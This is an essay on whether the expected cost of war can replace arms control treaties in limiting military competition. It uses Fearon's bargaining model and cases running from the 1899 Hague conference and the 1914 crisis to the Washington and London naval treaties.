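# Whether the Cost of War Can Replace Treaties in Limiting Military Competition

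## The claim and how to test it

Deterrence is keeping a rival from acting by making it expect that the act will fail or bring too much harm on itself. A state can deter by denial, with defences an attacker could not get through, or by punishment, with a threat of damage that would outweigh any victory. Punishment relies on the cost of war, which is what a state expects to lose by fighting, whoever wins, in lives, wealth, ruined territory and its leaders' hold on power. Nuclear weapons made that cost very high. If two rivals each have a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could still destroy the attacker, neither can expect to gain from an all-out war.

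An arms control treaty is a formal agreement that limits the number, type, testing or use of weapons. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles.

Rivals sometimes practise tacit restraint, holding back without signing anything, each expecting the other to respond in kind. The economist Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, pointed to the pause in nuclear testing that Washington and Moscow were then keeping without a signed text or a right of inspection. Each side probably abstained because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. Bomber patrols also seemed to follow unwritten traffic rules. Schelling thought such limits had to be simple enough for both sides to recognise without discussion, so "no nuclear weapons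 at all" can work, but a ceiling on their number or size probably cannot. The tacit understandings he could find mostly concerned what the two sides did with their weapons, and hardly ever how many they owned.

That observation matters because the idea that fear of war can replace treaties conflates two questions. The first is whether the cost of war prevented war. The second is whether it limited military competition, in which rivals respond to each other by building more or better weapons or deploying them faster. Two states can avoid fighting for fifty years while building weapons against each other the whole time.

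### Unnecessary, indispensable, or neither

In its strong form, the claim is that neither side will attack if both know that the damage from war would outweigh any gain from victory. Extra weapons then give neither side an advantage, so a sensible government stops building them, and a treaty could only oblige it to do what it would do anyway. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Gavin (2026) puts the point as a question to Cold War strategists: if mutual vulnerability is easy to achieve and lasts, why negotiate at all? By that logic, Washington should have been indifferent when Moscow built more missiles than it needed, or even pleased that its rival was wasting money. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists the same idea among the standard objections to negotiating over the exact make-up of arsenals.

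Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, is the best-known defender of the premise. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he argues that more nuclear states may mean fewer wars because the weapons raise the cost of war, while Scott Sagan expects more nuclear states to make the world less stable. A list of Waltz's theses from 1981, reprinted by Arms Control Wonk (2009), also includes the tentative claim that nuclear weapons may slow arms races. But in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz says that the United States has far more warheads than deterrence requires. That surplus is hard to explain if fear of war limits arming.

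One can also reach the conclusion without the premise. Mueller, a political scientist who thinks nuclear weapons had little effect on history, argues that governments wanting smaller arsenals should cut them without elaborate agreements.

Defenders of treaties answer that deterrence without them is wasteful and fragile. President Lyndon Johnson described the waste in a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*. Johnson was under pressure to build missile defences, and also more missiles to get through any Soviet defences. He expected Moscow to feel bound to do the same, and both countries would then have incurred "colossal costs" without making their people much safer. Schelling argues that deterrence is fragile because some weapons give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, so a government that wants peace may still attack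 in a crisis if it believes the other side is about to. False alarms make such an attack more likely.

The argument from waste is better supported than the argument from fragility. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis found it hard to name even one inadvertent war, meaning one in which both sides, just after it began, would have preferred to return to the peace they had. Gavin also calls the historical evidence for accidental war thin. This is only somewhat reassuring, because one accident with nuclear weapons could be catastrophic.

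People often mistake a different complaint, that treaties are out of reach, for the strong claim that they are superfluous. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Trachtenberg (2025) quotes supporters of new limits who warn of unnecessary force building without them, and disagrees. Trachtenberg argues that America's rivals want to overturn the status quo and so have no use for the stability a treaty would protect. Perkovich recalls a simpler version from Cold War critics, that countries can get arms control only when their relations are good enough that they don't need it, and replies that seeking restraint can itself improve relations.

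Another view is that deterrence and arms control depend on each other. Schelling and Morton Halperin set it out in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). As Jervis quotes them, they deny that arms control is an alternative to military policy. Fear of war gives two enemies a common interest in avoiding it, and agreements, written or not, can then protect the retaliatory forces that sustain that fear. Good arms control might therefore require more weapons of some kinds, and Schelling warned that it could cost money instead of saving it.

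Jervis accepts most of this but shows where it fails. A government that believes it must be able to destroy its rival's missiles, perhaps to protect distant allies, cannot also want those missiles to be safe from attack. Leaders also avoid crises partly because they might lose control of them. If arms control removed that danger altogether, starting small wars and making threats would look safer.

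### Three aims

Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three aims, which the Stimson Center calls canonical: to make an unwanted war less likely, to make war less destructive if it comes, and to make preparing for it cheaper and less risky. These aims are equally useful for judging deterrence. For any period of rivalry, one can ask how well the cost of war achieved each aim, and whether treaties or tacit restraint achieved it better.

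Deterrence by punishment might achieve the first aim and fail the other two. It works because war would be terrible, so it is hard to reconcile with efforts to make war less terrible. Schelling recognized that weapons that can devastate cities but cannot hit the enemy's missiles have a kind of virtue, because they give nobody a reason to strike first. A threat of punishment also sets no limit on the size or expense of the forces behind it.

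Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, argued in 1976 that two of the three aims of arms control were mostly irrelevant. By the Stimson Center's account, he thought war between the superpowers was extremely unlikely, doubted that arms control could do much to change the odds, and believed that only very low numbers of weapons would make a nuclear war less destructive. The remaining aim was saving money, and Brodie approved of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it spared both sides an expensive system that did not work well. His position is awkward for the strong claim because it shows that someone can believe deterrence has nearly eliminated great-power war and still want a treaty.

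The test should focus on what states built after signing a treaty. The signature itself proves little, because states also use negotiations to gain an advantage, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* stresses, and because, according to Perkovich, American presidents usually have to win support for a treaty by funding other weapons. A long peace is also weaker evidence than it seems. Jervis points out that a state content with its position will tend to keep the peace anyway, so one has to ask whether any state wanted to attack and held back because of the cost of war. The aims can also conflict. Schelling and Halperin conceded that an agreement that makes total war less likely may make local war more likely, and thought this could be a reasonable trade-off.

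### What costly war does to a bargain

Numbers make it easier to see whether fear of war should limit arming, even in principle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) starts from the puzzle of why states ever fight. Because war is destructive, two states that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to accept that result without fighting.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, say a province that they could divide. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each of them 15. War is then worth 50 − 15 = 35 to either side. Neither state will accept a share below 35, so the first can get at most 65. Any split that gives the first state between 35 and 65 is better for both than war. These splits form the bargaining range. In general, if *p* is the first state's chance of winning multiplied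 by the value of the prize, and *c* is the cost of war to each side, the range runs from *p* − *c* to *p* + *c*. Fearon measures the cost relative to the stakes, so a state that cares little about the province has a high cost of war even if the fighting would be light.

If the cost rises to 40 each, the range widens to between 10 and 90, and peace becomes easier to reach. So far this supports those who trust in the cost of war. But suppose the first state then buys weapons until its chance of winning is 60%.

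| First state's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Shares for the first state that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 35 to 65 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 to 90 |
| 60% | 15 | 45 to 75 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 to 100 |

With war costing 15, the range moves to between 45 and 75. If the two states settle in the middle, the first now gets 60 instead of 50. If it can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, as in Fearon's simplest model, it gets 75 instead of 65. Either way it gains 10 without a war, so arming leaves it better off if the weapons cost less than 10. Such better terms are called bargaining leverage. The last row counts against the strong claim, because the range still moves by 10 when war costs 40. A costlier war makes peace easier but leaves the reward for arming unchanged. If the second state then arms to match, the odds return to even, the old range comes back, and both states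 have lost what they spent on weapons. Researchers study this problem further with formal models of how much states arm.

The strong claim can be defended if we assume that the present split, 50 each, stands unless one side can credibly threaten war to change it. The first state would then rather fight than keep its 50 only if its percentage chance of winning, minus the cost of war, exceeds 50. If war costs 15, it needs a better than 65% chance, so arming until its chance is 60% gains it nothing. If war costs 40, it needs a better than 90% chance, and if war costs more than 50, no military superiority is enough. On that assumption, costly war removes the reward for arming.

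Much therefore depends on how disputes are settled in practice, especially whether a stronger military brings better terms when nobody believes its owner would choose all-out war. Jervis gives one reason to think military leverage could survive without a threat of all-out war. A government can begin a limited clash that might escalate and rely on both sides' fear of where it could end. It is much less clear whether a larger arsenal helps in such a contest.

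### Why states still fight costly wars

Fearon identifies three reasons why governments that weigh the costs sensibly might still go to war even when a bargaining range exists.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war. If the two states could not divide the province, the only possible outcomes would be 0 and 100, both outside the range of 35 to 65. His example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the war between France and Prussia in 1870. He argues that even then, the states could in principle have traded compensation or other concessions. Domestic politics and custom usually prevent such compromises more than the nature of the prize does.

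Private information, combined with reasons to misrepresent it, is a bigger problem. If both sides feel certain of victory, each will demand at least 85 of the 100, and no split can satisfy them. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about the forces on both sides, but sharing it would not have won a better offer. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. A weak state would make the same announcement as a strong one, so a government has to do something costly to be believed. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and building weapons. A state may therefore arm to show that it is serious, even when it hopes never to fight.

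The third reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and both sides know this. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The islands were hardly worth a war, but the Finns feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and he had no way to bind himself not to. They refused, and the Winter War followed. A declining state may likewise attack now because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. A rival's fast arms build-up can cause that fear, as can its economic growth.

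Weapons that favour the attacker can also make a peaceful bargain impossible. In the province example, if war costs 15 and whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time, a surprise attack is worth 70 − 15 = 55 to either side. Each side then needs at least 55 to leave the other alone, but there is only 100 to share. Both would prefer an even split to a war, yet neither can trust the other to keep to it. If war costs 40, each side needs only 30, and peace is possible again. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause a war by themselves; more plausibly, they narrow the range of bargains both sides would accept and make other causes of war harder to manage. Still, either a higher cost of war or a smaller advantage from striking first could make peace possible in this example, and an arms control agreement could provide the second.

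That agreement would face a commitment problem of its own, since no court or police force could make states comply. Schelling thought the main sanction was each side's expectation that if it broke the agreement, the other would too. This sanction is weak against breakout, in which one side quickly arms beyond the agreed level to attack or coerce its rival before the rival can respond. The value of an arms limit therefore depends on how soon each side would detect a violation by the other and what it could still do in response.

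## 1890s to 1914: the belief that war had become too costly

The belief that great powers could no longer afford to fight each other predates nuclear weapons. Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, gave up finance and spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war. In *Is War Now Impossible?*, the 1899 English abridgment, he told the journalist W. T. Stead that by war he meant one between great powers, above all one that set Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy against France and Russia, and not colonial expeditions or "frontier brawls".

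### Bloch: a war nobody could finish

Bloch's argument began with the rifle. Soldiers could now fire several shots without reloading, smokeless powder hid them, and their bullets flew almost flat, hitting anything in their path for a mile or more. Bloch estimated that a soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, when France and Germany had last fought. A hundred men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action while the attackers crossed 300 yards. Both sides would therefore dig in, battles would last for days without settling anything, and eventually neither army would be able to advance. Meanwhile the war would cut off trade and disrupt industry, so governments' income would shrink as their spending rose. Bloch expected the war to end in famine, bankruptcy and the collapse of the social order.

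Some of Bloch's figures look doubtful. He cites experts who thought French artillery was 116 times as deadly as in 1870, then soon estimates that a battery had become twelve to fifteen times as powerful. But he was right about the kind of war that was coming. After a few weeks of movement in 1914, the armies in France dug trenches and barely moved for more than three years, and by the early 1920s the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires had collapsed. He underestimated how long countries and their armies could endure such a war. Governments borrowed, rationed food and converted factories to make shells, and soldiers kept attacking trenches long after he thought they would have learned to stop.

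Bloch called a great war "impossible" because he thought nobody could fight one to a decision and that trying would be suicide. He accepted that one could still start, and predicted terrible slaughter at the beginning, because armies would have to learn from experience what their weapons could do. That is a problem for anyone who relies on the cost of war to keep the peace, since the cost can deter leaders only if they know it beforehand. Bloch said the officers he consulted mostly accepted his facts but not his conclusion. He also didn't think that fear of war was limiting armies, and complained that governments were wasting the resources of civilisation on preparing for a war they could not fight.

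### Angell: a war not worth winning

Whereas Bloch thought the cost of fighting had risen, the English-born writer Norman Angell thought the gains from winning had shrunk. *The Great Illusion* (Angell, 1910) begins with the fear behind the arms race between Britain and Germany. Each country armed because it expected an attack, and it expected an attack because everyone assumed that conquest made a nation richer.

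Angell thought this assumption was out of date because modern wealth consists largely of credit and contracts, which depend on confidence. If a conqueror seizes property, confidence collapses and the conqueror's own banks and traders, who have lent to and done business with the victims, are ruined too. If the conqueror respects property, the wealth stays with the people who already had it. When Germany annexed Alsace in 1871, Angell wrote, no individual German gained a single mark's worth of Alsatian property. Investors did not seem to think military power made a country safer for their money. Belgian 3 per cent government bonds traded at 96, and the equivalent German bonds at 82.

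Angell wrote that public ignorance made war "not only possible, but extremely likely", though people often remember him as claiming, just before 1914, that war had become impossible. He complained that critics kept confusing his argument that war was foolish with a claim that it was impossible. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* was still correcting the mistake more than a century later. Angell wanted to change public opinion. Once people stopped believing that conquest was profitable, they would have less motive to attack and therefore less need for defence.

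Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, said in 1910 that Angell's argument might be true but could not influence nations until they were convinced of it. Even a government that accepts the argument still has to arm if it suspects that its neighbour does not. Angell also applied his theory only to fully industrialised nations with developed credit systems and a heavy dependence on foreign trade, as Jones (1915) observed in *The Economics of War and Conquest*. That describes Britain and Germany much better than Serbia or Russia, and the crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans.

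### The Hague conferences

Governments were meanwhile trying to limit arms by agreement. In August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited them to a peace conference at The Hague. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, notes that the Russians wanted only to stop armaments from growing, a less ambitious aim than the public supposed. Money was one reason. According to EBSCO's account, Russia's finance minister thought a ten-year freeze could bring the leading military states down to Russia's level.

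Delegates from 26 governments met in May 1899. The Russian colonel Gilinsky proposed that for five years no state should increase its military budget or its peacetime troops at home. Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff of Germany replied that troop numbers meant little by themselves, because an army's strength also depended on railways, fortresses, the length of military service and the training of reserves, and a limit on one factor would leave the others free. This was a reasonable objection, but Germany also had a simpler reason to object, which was that its army law already provided for growth until 1902 or 1903. The Spectator reported that Schwarzhoff also denied that armaments were a crushing burden, saying that Germany had never been so prosperous.

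Wehberg (1921), in *The Limitation of Armaments*, a history first published in French in 1914, records how the other proposals failed. A Russian naval officer suggested capping naval budgets for three years, at a level governments could set above their current spending. The British, French and American delegates said they could not bind their parliaments. Every great power except Russia voted against a freeze on new types of rifle. Germany, Britain, Italy and Japan were willing to accept a ban on submarines if everyone else did, but France and the United States were among those who refused. In the debate on naval guns, Admiral Fisher of Britain said that any such restriction would be hard to supervise.

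The International Peace Conference resolved unanimously that restricting military spending was "extremely desirable" and asked governments to study the matter. It also produced declarations against bombs dropped from balloons, projectiles that spread poison gas, and expanding bullets. These declarations restricted how armies could fight but did not limit their size.

The second conference, in 1907, achieved even less on armaments. Britain planned to reintroduce the 1899 resolution because the question had become more urgent. Germany did not think it pressing and France considered it academic, according to the Auckland Star's *The Hague Conference* (1907). *1907 Second Hague Peace Conference*, a history on the GlobalSecurity website, attributes Germany's attitude largely to concern for its navy. Germany saw limits as an attempt to stop its fleet from growing, and a freeze would have preserved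 Britain's lead.

Angell pointed out that Europe's great expansion of armaments dated roughly from the first Hague conference. He blamed the diplomats for trying to change the machinery of international politics without changing the ideas behind it. But the objections Wehberg records are mostly practical and concern relative strength, new inventions and checking compliance. A government that accepted the argument of *The Great Illusion* could still have raised them.

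### Where limits worked and where nobody tried

Smaller agreements did better. After the War of 1812, Britain and the United States risked a shipbuilding contest on the lakes between Canada and the United States. The Rush-Bagot agreement of 1817 limited each side to one armed vessel on Lake Ontario and two on the upper lakes, none larger than 100 tons or with more than one 18-pound cannon. Either side could leave at six months' notice, but neither did. The United States did not follow the terms strictly, and by 1909 it had ten vessels with 72 guns on the lakes while Canada had one ship. When asked about this in parliament, a Canadian minister said that the agreement had been useful and that Canada still considered itself bound by it. This relaxed answer suggests that by then the agreement depended on good relations at least as much as it helped to preserve them.

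Argentina and Chile went further in 1902, agreeing not to acquire the warships they had on order, to reduce their existing fleets, and to give eighteen months' notice of any increase during the next five years. In a protocol of January 1903, Chile promised to disarm one battleship and Argentina two. Checking compliance was unusually easy because the new ships were still in Italian and British yards. The two governments told the builders not to release the ships without the consent of the British king, whom they had already chosen as arbitrator.

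Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, offer a general explanation for why some limits last. States are reluctant to give up a weapon with high military value. An agreement has a better chance if it draws a clear line, if each side can see whether the other is complying, and if it needs only a few states to work. Rush-Bagot met all these conditions. The Russian proposals at The Hague met hardly any, because they involved 26 governments and included limits on rifle weight and bullet speed.

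Favourable conditions are not enough, though, as the naval competition between Britain and France shows. Only two states took part, and each could easily see what the other was building. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) traces the contest from 1840, when a diplomatic crisis over Syria led France to seek a fleet as large as Britain's rather than two-thirds its size. France turned to steam and later to armoured ships, hoping that new technology would make Britain's larger fleet obsolete, and Britain matched each step. The British public panicked about invasion three times. France invited the British to observe its dockyards in 1853 and 1861, but Britain declined both times. The two governments never negotiated over numbers. By 1866 Britain had recovered its old lead of three to two, and the contest was over.

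*To Arms Control or Not* compares the Anglo-French naval race with the Soviet-American nuclear competition, in which arms talks were almost constant. Neither the problem of comparing unlike forces nor the quality of intelligence explains the difference. The best explanation is that the naval race had little to do with the rest of Anglo-French relations. The two countries fought as allies in the Crimean War and signed a trade treaty while still trying to outbuild each other, so neither needed an arms agreement to protect the rest of the relationship. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two cases, and the study does not establish why the naval race was so separate. Still, the Anglo-French case comes closest in this period to supporting the idea that states can do without treaties, since the rivals avoided war and eventually stopped racing. According to the study, the main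 restraint on their building was that extra defence spending brought so little benefit.

### Britain and Germany

Germany's fleet was central to its relations with Britain. The German navy laws of 1898 and 1900 provided for a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted it to be strong enough that Britain would lose too many ships in defeating it and would then be exposed to other rivals. He expected the cost of war to deter Britain, and this was the argument for building the fleet, not for limiting it. *To Arms Control or Not* notes that the plan also assumed Britain could not concentrate its own fleet in the North Sea. Britain then settled its disputes with France and brought battleships home.

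In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed that it made older ones obsolete, including Britain's own. This reduced Britain's head start over Germany. From 1908 Germany began four of the new ships a year, and in 1909, after a scare about secret German shipbuilding, the British government agreed to order eight at once. British naval spending rose from about £32 million in 1908–09 to more than £50 million in 1914–15. When war broke out, Britain had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers in service and Germany had 17.

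Britain and Germany talked repeatedly about slowing their naval buildup. The most serious attempt came in February 1912, when Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin. Germany was about to pass another navy law, which would add three battleships and keep more of the fleet ready for action. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg was interested in a naval deal, but in return he wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany became involved in a war without clearly being the aggressor. The British cabinet feared that this would leave France without support, so it offered only to promise that Britain would take no part in an unprovoked attack on Germany. Germany considered this insufficient and passed the navy law.

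A political link had therefore brought the two sides to the table and then prevented a deal. They might have been able to agree on ships alone. Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy from 1911, proposed a one-year "naval holiday" in which neither side would start a new battleship. The proposal failed, but in 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones, close to what Britain wanted. The naval race slowed in its last two years, mainly because the competition had moved to land. Germany needed the money for its army, which it enlarged by more than 100,000 men in 1913.

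### Why the cost of war did not stop it in 1914

Fear of war may have helped the great powers get through crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans between 1905 and 1913 without fighting each other. It did not prevent war in the summer of 1914. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Austria-Hungary obtained a promise of German support and declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia mobilized its army, and Germany declared war on Russia and France and invaded Belgium. Britain joined the war on 4 August, and around nine million soldiers had died by the time it ended.

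One explanation is that the leaders did not know what they were starting. Most general staffs planned for a war lasting months, and by the winter of 1914 the main armies were short of shells. If this is right, the cost of war can still deter, provided it is obvious to everyone. Nuclear weapons would then have solved the problem by making the damage quick and easy to imagine.

But ignorance of the likely cost can't fully explain the war, because several leading decision-makers had a fair idea of how destructive it would be. In 1905, a year before he became chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke warned the Kaiser that the next war would be a long struggle that would exhaust Germany even if it won. In late July 1914 he wrote that a general war would ruin the civilisation of most of Europe for decades. Grey told the Austrian ambassador that such a war would bring down European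 credit and industry, which is close to what Bloch and Angell had said.

A second explanation is that German leaders foresaw the cost, or much of it, and fought anyway because they expected to be worse off later. Russia was enlarging its army and using French loans to build railways towards the German border, and was due to finish by about 1917. According to a note by the German foreign secretary, Moltke argued in spring 1914 for a preventive war while Germany still had a chance of winning. This is the commitment problem again, since Russia could not convincingly promise not to use its future strength.

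The province example shows how this affects deterrence. Suppose that Germany has an even chance of winning now, that war would cost it 15, and that in a few years it will have to settle for 20 of the 100 at stake. War now is worth 50 − 15 = 35. That is less than the 50 Germany has today but more than the 20 it expects to be left with, so it fights. If war cost 40 instead, fighting would be worth only 10, and Germany would do better to accept its decline. The cost of war can therefore deter even a preventive war, but only if it exceeds everything the declining state expects to lose. Arming still matters when war is costly, because Russia's build-up helped to create the motive for war before Russia had used it to threaten anyone. A limit on both armies might have removed that motive, if Germany could have trusted Russia to keep to it.

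This second explanation fits the German evidence best, but it doesn't exclude the first, because leaders who fear the future have good reason to hope for a quick victory. Moltke feared a long war, but he planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia.

Another explanation is that alliances and mobilization schedules left too little time for anyone to act on their fears. The German plan required an attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilization, so Germany could hardly mobilize without invading a neutral country. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August whether the army could march only against Russia, Moltke said it could not. In such a crisis, the cost of war deters governments only if they have time to think about it. Limits on the number of battleships or soldiers would not have given them that time. A compulsory delay between the breakdown of talks and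 the start of fighting, one of the schemes in Wehberg's collection, might have helped more.

The governments were partly responsible for the shortage of time. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support more than three weeks before the first declaration of war, knowing that Russia might intervene. Jervis's doubts about accidental war also apply here, because it is hard to show that the German or Austro-Hungarian government wanted to restore the prewar peace once the fighting had begun.

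Alliances and understandings also changed how the cost of war affected the decisions of countries that had not started the quarrel. By the time Britain had to decide, peace in Europe was no longer possible, and it had to choose between joining the war and staying out. Grey told the House of Commons on 3 August that Britain would suffer little more by fighting than by standing aside, because the war would ruin its trade either way. He was using the economic dependence that Angell had thought should keep nations at peace as an argument for entering the war.

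## 1919 to 1945: naval treaties, failed disarmament and the non-use of gas

After 1918, no government could claim not to know what a great war would cost, yet the United States, Japan and Britain, which had just won one on the same side, were soon building battleships against each other. If ignorance of that cost had been the main problem in 1914, fear of another such war should have kept the peace and made large fleets look pointless. The US Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history, Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain was about to start four battlecruisers larger than anything afloat. Fanning (1994) records in *Peace And Disarmament* that Japan's naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921. In the 1922 budgets, the navy took 32% of government spending in Japan, 12% in the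 United States and 9% in Britain.

None of the three governments wanted to fight the others. What worried them was the bill for the ships.

### The Washington bargain

In November 1921 President Warren Harding brought the naval powers together in Washington. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, startled the first session by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Harding's plan was to talk sweetly at first and, if the others refused, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!" The United States could afford a race much better than Britain or Japan. But Harding was partly bluffing, because senators were already trying to cut the naval budget, and Hughes doubted the public would pay for a large building programme.

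The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It mainly concerned capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of every large fleet. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these ceilings on total tonnage:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
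| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The tonnage limits for capital ships were in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Carriers could not exceed 27,000 tons, although each navy could build two of up to 33,000 tons, using hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. With a few exceptions, including two new ships for Britain, no signatory could start building a capital ship for ten years.

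The treaty also named the ships each navy could keep: 18 American, 22 British and 10 Japanese, with 10 each for France and Italy. The three largest navies had to give up nearly all the rest, which by the count in *Washington Naval Treaty* came to 30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese ships, some of them only planned. The navies had six months to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition and aiming instruments of the condemned ships, and another year to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets.

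Japan's admirals disliked the ratio because it gave them 60% of the American fleet's strength, and they thought they needed at least 70% for the one decisive battle they expected to fight. But Japan's economic output was only 18% of America's, so an unlimited race would probably have left its fleet much further behind. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, understood this and, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains, saw that the treaty limiting Japan's fleet would also shrink the fleet that threatened it.

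American codebreakers, who were reading Japan's cables, had confirmed that Tokyo would accept 60%. In return, Katō obtained an agreement that the United States, Britain and Japan would not build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. An American fleet crossing the ocean would therefore arrive far from supplies and repairs. The agreement made it harder for either navy to attack the other, which a limit on ships alone would not have done. It also left the Philippines almost impossible to defend, as American naval officers complained at the time.

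### What the treaty saved

From the signing of the treaty until the end of 1936, the United States, Britain and Japan began only two capital ships, the British *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Coe and Vaynman (2019) conclude in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, while other kinds of arming continued. But Fanning calls the building holiday a sham because the British and Americans turned some condemned ships into carriers, and he repeats a contemporary joke that the race had slowed from "a fast gallop to a slow trot". "Sham" seems too strong, since the treaty permitted the conversions and counted them towards the limits on carriers.

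A more serious objection is that governments short of money would have stopped building anyway. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, argued in 1927 that reason and each country's economic circumstances really limited navies, and that treaty limits were pleasant but unnecessary. His argument resembles the claim that fear of war makes treaties unnecessary, except that the expense to taxpayers, rather than fear, restrains governments.

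Cruisers provide a rough test of Churchill's view. These smaller, faster warships scouted for the fleet and attacked or protected trade. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. The same governments, with the same budgets and memories of the war, kept competing in cruisers after they had stopped building battleships. The comparison is imperfect because cruisers were cheaper and Britain needed many of them to protect its trade. Still, it suggests that thrift alone would not have stopped battleship building for so long.

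### Cruisers, London and Japan's exit

Before the treaty, most cruisers displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns. After 1922, navies wanted the largest cruisers the treaty permitted. The treaty was only one cause of this demand. American officers had already asked for 10,000-ton cruisers. They had admired Britain's *Hawkins* class during the war, and they needed ships that could cross the Pacific with few places to refuel.

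The three main naval powers met at Geneva in 1927 but failed to agree on limits for cruisers. Britain wanted to keep 70, the United States wanted fewer and larger ones, and Japan wanted a better ratio. An American admiral threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by America's "unlimited wealth", and a senior American diplomat later lost his temper with the British in public.

The economic crash of 1929 made governments keener to save money. In 1930 they agreed on limits in London, which appear in full in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The treaty extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and took nine more capital ships out of service, five of them British. It allowed the United States 18 cruisers with heavy guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and set total tonnages for lighter cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan's allowance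 for cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined was 69.75% of America's, just short of the 70% its admirals demanded, but its allowance for heavy cruisers was only about 60%. The Americans promised to delay finishing their last three heavy cruisers, which would keep Japan above 70% in that class until after 1935.

France and Italy did not accept these new ceilings, so the other three powers added an "escalator" clause. If one of them felt threatened by an outsider's shipbuilding, it could exceed its limit after explaining why, and the other two could raise theirs in proportion.

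Fleets could still grow under the London limits. The United States had neglected its cruisers and could now build more. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, it eventually completed 18 heavy and nine light cruisers under the two treaties. Such a limit may still be useful if it shows a rival where the building will stop, but it does not save money for a country that would otherwise have built less.

The compromise nearly failed in Tokyo. Admiral Katō Kanji, the navy's chief of staff, insisted on a clear 70%, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had to appeal to the emperor to get the treaty accepted. Hamaguchi was shot soon after winning final approval and died months later. Katō's allies then forced supporters of the treaties out of the navy's leading posts.

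At the end of 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Japan wanted the same limit as the United States and Britain. They refused, and in January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out of a second conference in London. The Los Angeles Times wrote "So now for a naval race!", and American leaders were confident that they would win it.

In the 1920s governments thought cutting naval budgets would help their economies, but in the mid-1930s many saw warship orders as a way to create jobs. Any agreement that relied on the wish to save money was vulnerable to such a change. Compliance had also become harder to check, because the London treaty covered several classes of ship with different size limits. By 1933 American and British delegates suspected Japan of cheating, but they could not agree on how to punish a violator.

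The United States, Britain and France signed a new naval treaty in 1936. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for capital ships and lowered the gun limit from 16 inches to 14, but the lower limit would not apply if a signatory of the Washington treaty failed to join (text held by the National Library of New Zealand). Japan stayed out, so the gun limit returned to 16 inches. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

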